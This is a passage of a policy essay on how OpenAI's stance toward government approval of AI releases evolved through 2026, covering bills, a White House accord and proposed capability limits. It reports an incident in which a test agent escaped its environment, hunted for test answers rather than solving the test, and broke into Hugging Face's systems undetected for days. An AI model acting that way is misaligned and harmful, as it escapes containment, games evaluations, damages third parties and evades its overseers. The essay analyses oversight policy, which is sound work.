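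OpenAI's commercial interests explain its opposition to a veto in 2026 well, but explain Altman's call for licensing in 2023 less well. They cannot show whether he believed what he said at either date. He would have made the same request to Congress whether he sincerely thought a veto would be harmful or only wanted to protect a share sale. Private messages from early 2025 about why he dropped the agency proposal might reveal his motive, as might a case in which he supported a rule that clearly hurt OpenAI more than its competitors.

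## Did the June 2026 position survive the following six months?

On 21 July 2026, seven weeks after the date on its blueprint, OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent it was testing had broken out of the test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a site where developers share AI models. Hugging Face had announced the intrusion five days earlier and suspected that an autonomous AI agent was behind it.

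The agent ran on GPT-5.6, which OpenAI had opened to the public on 9 July, and on an unnamed, more capable prototype. OpenAI had lowered the models' guardrails and set them a cybersecurity test. Instead of solving it, they searched for the answers, which Hugging Face might have held. The agent was loose on the internet for more than four days and also targeted a second AI company. OpenAI seems to have taken several days to notice. It then deactivated the prototype, and Altman said on a podcast that the company had paused training.

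The break-in complicated the argument over release approvals. OpenAI said it had never meant to release the prototype, so neither a rule blocking releases nor the compulsory pre-release test in OpenAI's blueprint would have applied to it. The blueprint's periodic assessments of models in internal use might have exposed the weak containment if an assessor had checked it in time. The licence Altman proposed in 2023 would have applied more directly because it covered development. An agency could have set conditions for tests like this one and withdrawn the licence of a company that broke them.

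Officials had also discussed GPT-5.6 with OpenAI before its public launch. Those discussions did not prevent the break-in either, though the prototype may have carried out most of it. Helen Toner's objection that release is the wrong moment for a check fits this case well.

### Altman and Congress after the break-in

Altman was in Washington on 29 July to talk to lawmakers about OpenAI's next model. He told reporters that he supported federal AI legislation and was "certainly" in favour of guardrails on AI and cybersecurity, according to PYMNTS's *Sam Altman Voices Support for Federal AI Guardrails During DC Visit* (2026), which drew on reports by Bloomberg, Politico and CNBC. He said he had not discussed particular bills. He thought it was important for the federal government to be able to test models with new levels of capability, but he did not commit to mandatory vetting.

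"Vetting" can mean a test or an approval. If it meant approval, Altman was declining to support something he had opposed in June. If it meant a compulsory test, he was less definite than OpenAI, which had already asked Congress for one. His few answers to reporters after a meeting aren't enough to tell which he had in mind.

His answer about the new model is more informative. When reporters asked when or if OpenAI would release it, he said, "Not sure. That's part of what we're here to talk about." He was due to meet the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, that week. Altman spoke as if the release partly depended on his conversations in Washington, though no statute gave Wiles or the lawmakers any say over it.

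On 10 August, 29 House Democrats wrote to Altman about the break-in at Hugging Face. They wanted congressional hearings, a full investigation and federal guardrails, and they asked OpenAI to publish its logs and answer 23 questions within two weeks. They asked whether training had resumed and, if so, how the company had decided that it was safe. They also asked whether the model Altman was reportedly previewing to the White House "for approval" came from the same family as the ones that broke into Hugging Face.

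They also asked about a decision from February, when OpenAI rated a model high risk for cybersecurity but released it without certain safeguards against misalignment, which is when a model pursues a goal in ways its developers did not intend. The company reasoned that the model could not act on its own for long periods. But that same month, OpenAI acknowledged that it had no robust way to measure this ability.

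This is a fairly strong argument for letting somebody outside the company judge whether its safeguards are good enough. The members did not draw that conclusion, since they asked for guardrails in general and did not propose that the government approve models.

### Lehane's request for mandatory rules

In September OpenAI asked for regulation in stronger terms. On the 9th, Lehane wrote in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (2026) that the prospect of AI speeding up its own development "demands more than voluntary commitments". He asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before it adjourned. The rules would depend on what a model could do and apply only to a handful of well-funded companies.

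Lehane referred Congress to the June blueprint for the overall plan but went further in places. He thought developers should have to monitor their models for misalignment and show that their safeguards worked. If a model got past another organisation's security during development or testing and reached protected systems or data, the developer should also have to notify that organisation promptly in writing. Under that rule, OpenAI would have had to notify Hugging Face. Developers can only report intrusions they notice, which is presumably one reason Lehane also wanted compulsory monitoring.

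Lehane also wanted governments to set "shared safety bars for when and how development should slow or stop". These bars would be a kind of pass mark, which the June evaluation lacked, and would apply to development as well as release. But he did not say what would happen to a company that missed one. He wrote that OpenAI would itself slow or stop work on systems it could not sufficiently safeguard, as its own safety framework required. His wording leaves open whether governments would enforce the bars or let each company decide whether it had met them.

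The Next Web's *OpenAI asks Congress for mandatory national AI safety rules before it adjourns* listed "mandatory alignment-evaluation gates before deployment" among Lehane's requests, but Lehane mentioned the gate only as something OpenAI had introduced for its new Astra model. Astra had to go through an alignment evaluation before the company deployed it more broadly among its own staff. OpenAI ran this gate itself and could change it. Requesting a legal gate would have been a large change from June, since such a gate becomes release approval if the government decides who gets through.

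Lehane was more accommodating about state laws than OpenAI had been in June. He did not repeat the request for preemption, although the blueprint he recommended contained it, and he wrote that harmonising state laws did not mean "freezing requirements in place". He also endorsed four California bills:

- SB 813, on designating independent organisations that can assess AI risks
- AB 1405, on the registration and independence of AI auditors
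- AB 1864, on screening orders for synthetic genes
- SB 1119, on protecting children who use companion chatbots

OpenAI had not endorsed some of these bills earlier. Lehane said the company reconsidered because of the recent jump in AI capabilities. Governor Newsom signed two of the four that month.

The Next Web was suspicious of the whole list because large AI companies already did everything on it. A federal law would therefore cost them little, while a smaller company might have to build a new department to comply. Lehane's exemption for smaller developers addresses most of this concern.

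The article also noted that OpenAI had not commented on the Florida attorney general's new proposal for criminal sanctions against AI companies, which included a power to suspend a company from operating in the state. This omission matters more here because that power is close to the one Altman endorsed in 2023, when he agreed with Graham that an agency should be able to take a company out of business.

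### Pacing and safety cases

Three days after Lehane's post, on Saturday 12 September, Altman backed a call from Dario Amodei to "pace the frontier". That week Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, had resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of gambling with people's lives. Amodei had asked Washington for an antitrust waiver, because competitors who agree to hold back their products may be breaking competition law.

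On social media late on Sunday, Altman welcomed a federal framework with consistent safety requirements but wrote that OpenAI did not need "to wait for an anti-trust exemption or legislation" before starting. Constantin (2026) reports in *Sam Altman* that Altman did not mean stopping when he called for pacing. According to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026), he worried about capabilities getting "ahead of alignment and monitoring" and was excited by ideas such as independent auditors.

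The most specific part was about training. Altman wrote that the industry's older safety policies, including OpenAI's own, had focused on releasing finished models and did not cover development. OpenAI now wrote "explicit safety cases" before training runs that it expected to increase capability significantly. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that an activity is safe enough to go ahead.

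In 2023 Altman told Hawley that models should pass safety standards "before training" but did not explain how anyone could test a model that did not exist yet. A safety case is a reasonable answer, because the developer can base its argument on smaller models, the planned security measures and what it will do if something goes wrong.

Other dangerous industries have used safety cases for decades, and a regulator usually reads them. In Britain, an offshore oil platform cannot operate until the regulator accepts its safety case. Altman did not mention any outsider who would read OpenAI's safety cases or could reject one. If Congress gave a regulator that power, the result would be something like the licence to develop models that he had asked for in 2023.

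The White House was not receptive. Trump wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART" president, ABC News reported. Vice President JD Vance accepted that AI had risks, but said it felt a bit like a Trojan horse that so many AI companies were "begging the government to regulate them". But Hakeem Jeffries, whom Altman had met in June, wanted Congress to act urgently and cited the chief executives' calls to slow down.

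On 15 September Lehane told a roundtable of lawmakers in Washington that OpenAI supported parts of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill. The proposal he endorsed would require the largest AI companies to submit their models to independent audits. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* called this the first time the company had supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. The June blueprint had already asked Congress for yearly audits, though this may have been the first time OpenAI backed such a requirement in an actual bill.

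### The White House accord

Two weeks later, on 29 September, Trump and technology executives signed an accord on AI safety at the White House. The accord needed no legislation. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026), Trump also signed an order that day directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

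The accord's four layers are controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and oversight by the company's board. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* describes it as voluntary, with room for later legislation. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) adds that it includes protections against models entering systems they should not, as had happened at Hugging Face. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety and used the signing to back a rapid expansion of data centres.

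The Super Intelligence Force, a government task force chaired by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, follows up on the accord. It formally adopted its charter in mid-October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reports that the task force began work with a 120-day deadline and told AI companies to report incidents.

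On 3 December the task force and the accord's six signatories (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX) agreed on its first deadlines. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them. By 31 December each company is to hire an external auditor, form an internal team to monitor model safety and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027 each should have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

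A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor, because the auditor has no deadline for finishing. The pledges are voluntary, and none lets an auditor or an official hold back a model.

OpenAI could accept all this without changing its June position. It had asked Congress to require yearly audits, while the accord contained only a promise to hire auditors. Three weeks before the signing, Lehane had written that voluntary industry standards would "complement—not replace" mandatory federal rules, so by the company's own account the accord was not enough.

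### Does the administration already approve releases?

In *The strongest AI bills yet*, Transformer's weekly briefing of 4 December, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) remarked in a parenthesis that a law requiring approval before release would in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach, which they did not describe. If they are right, OpenAI was by then subject to something like the system that Altman had gone to Washington to prevent.

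Trump's June order made the administration's review legally voluntary and ruled out licensing. The review's rules were still secret in September, when The Next Web noted that the only companies that had read them were established ones.

In June 2026, officials got both OpenAI and Anthropic to restrict new models, so a developer with a powerful model may show it to officials first and wait if they object. For the largest developers, this can work much like release approval, though there is no published standard or clear right of appeal, and the White House has denied that anyone needs its permission. The evidence is strongest for the summer of 2026. Much less is public about how officials handled releases in the autumn, so "current approach" may overstate how regular the practice had become.

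OpenAI complied, and in July Altman treated what would happen to the next model as something to discuss with the government. But compliance is weak evidence of agreement when refusing is risky, and the company had complained about the limits on GPT-5.6 at the time. When reporters raised mandatory vetting in July, Altman did not support it.

### Three bills with a power to block

When Altman visited in June, none of the main written proposals would have let the government block a model because it did badly on a test. By early December, three proposals would allow this. Representative Lori Trahan had revised the FRONTIER Act, Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy had published a draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff had introduced the MONITOR Act. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate advanced models, according to Hashim and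 colleagues, whose comparison the table follows.

| Bill | Who tests | Who can block a release | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Independent verification organisations | The government, but with no binding federal safety standards | Stronger state laws remain |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Government evaluators working inside the companies | The Commerce Secretary, if a model seems unacceptably dangerous | Stronger state laws remain |
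| MONITOR Act | Independent verification organisations | The government, which must approve a model before release | Stronger state laws remain |

The MONITOR Act is closest to what Altman asked for in 2023. It would create a licensing system for advanced models, so Kestrel, the hypothetical model whose safeguards failed one time in ten, could not go on sale until the government approved it. The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive. It would let the government stop Kestrel, but the company would have no binding federal standard for judging in advance whether one failure in ten was too many.

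The SAFE AI Act would give the government the most control over a company's internal work. Government evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally and before release, and the model would have to meet government standards. Developers would be liable for unintended actions their models took against third parties, which would seem to cover a break-in like the one at Hugging Face. The draft would also let CAISI limit how fast a company's models improve or how much it puts into developing them, and require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research.

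Even an evaluator inside OpenAI might not have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, which happened during a test. The evaluator could have questioned the containment beforehand or noticed the escape sooner, but might equally have been running the test.

Timing is the draft's main weakness. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would not apply for 18 months. A developer that releases a major model every six weeks could release about 13 before then.

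None of the three bills would preempt stronger state laws, which Hashim and colleagues called a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. In June, OpenAI had offered to accept federal duties in exchange for a single national law on frontier safety. The new bills would instead add a veto and leave those state laws in place, so OpenAI, which already disliked vetoes in June, had more reason to dislike these bills.

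None of the bills looked close to passing. Only the SAFE AI Act had sponsors from both parties, and Maloy was its only Republican. Jay Obernolte, who had led the original FRONTIER Act with Trahan, was still in talks with her but had not formally joined the revised version. Bills that have not passed lapse when a Congress ends, so the sponsors would probably have to start again in January 2027, with Democrats in control. Trump could still veto whatever they passed.

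OpenAI's support for the audits in the FRONTIER Act is weak evidence of what it thinks of the revised bill. Lehane expressed that support in September for parts of the earlier version, and it did not extend to a power to block.

### "People must remain in control of the future"

On 30 November Altman and Greg Brockman set out the limits they thought AI developers should accept. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which the company also signed, they argued that AI should increase what people can do. They gave this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people".

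Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, quotes their strongest commitment, which was that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gave up humanity's control over its future. They thought every leading developer should be willing to promise the same. They added that OpenAI had paused training and testing of its most capable models in September, after an agent escaped from a training environment, and that the pause had come at "a real competitive cost".

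The proposal's first principle is that there should be limits on how far AI may exceed people, which can loosen as safety methods improve and people themselves become more capable. The second is that a developer should have to show it has enough safeguards before passing each threshold. Under the proposal, the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what the models do.

To measure capability, Altman and Brockman suggested perplexity, which they called the "closest approximation of model IQ". It is pretraining loss, the measure Jakub Pachocki had proposed, on a different scale. A language model reads a text and, at each step, gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). If it gave the tokens that actually came next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

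loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*, and perplexity = e^loss.

A model that gives each correct token a probability of one in eight has a loss of about 2.08 and a perplexity of 8. It is as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely tokens. Better models have lower perplexity, so a limit on capability would be a minimum perplexity. Developers might agree, for example, not to go below a perplexity of 5 until they had shown that certain safeguards worked.

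A company can calculate perplexity during training, long before release. But scores are comparable only if companies use the same text and adjust for the different ways their models divide it into tokens. Like pretraining loss, perplexity leaves out what reinforcement learning adds, which may include the skills the agent used to get into Hugging Face. Altman and Brockman did not propose a figure for the first limit.

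They wrote that society must decide how far AI should exceed human intelligence. But according to Constantin, they did not say who would check that companies kept to the limits, or what would happen to a company that broke them. They therefore neither requested nor ruled out a government veto. They also left open whether a regulator, an auditor or the other companies would judge if a developer's safeguards were sufficient.

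In 2023, "Governance of superintelligence" was clearer about this and gave the job to an international authority. The 2026 statement has a more definite measure but no such authority. Altman is still interested in international rules. He told the UN Security Council in September that countries should adopt shared standards for frontier AI, but they could do that and still leave each release to the developer.

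The draft SAFE AI Act nearly supplies what the statement lacks. Under the draft, CAISI could limit the growth of a company's AI capabilities, and the government could enforce those limits. Altman and Brockman wanted developers to agree on roughly the same kind of limits among themselves.

### Where OpenAI stood on the power to block

Between June and early December 2026, neither Altman nor OpenAI appears to have endorsed giving the government power to block releases. They also seem to have stopped arguing against such a power in their main policy statements. Lehane described in some detail the rules the company wanted from Congress, without requesting or opposing a veto.

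But OpenAI did not withdraw its objection. In September Lehane was still recommending the June blueprint, which would not let CAISI approve or block deployments. He also wrote that OpenAI expected to support serious proposals that raised the safety bar, even if they were "not exactly what we would have designed". That would allow the company to back a bill that included a power to block deployments. By early December OpenAI had taken no known public position on that power in any of the three bills.
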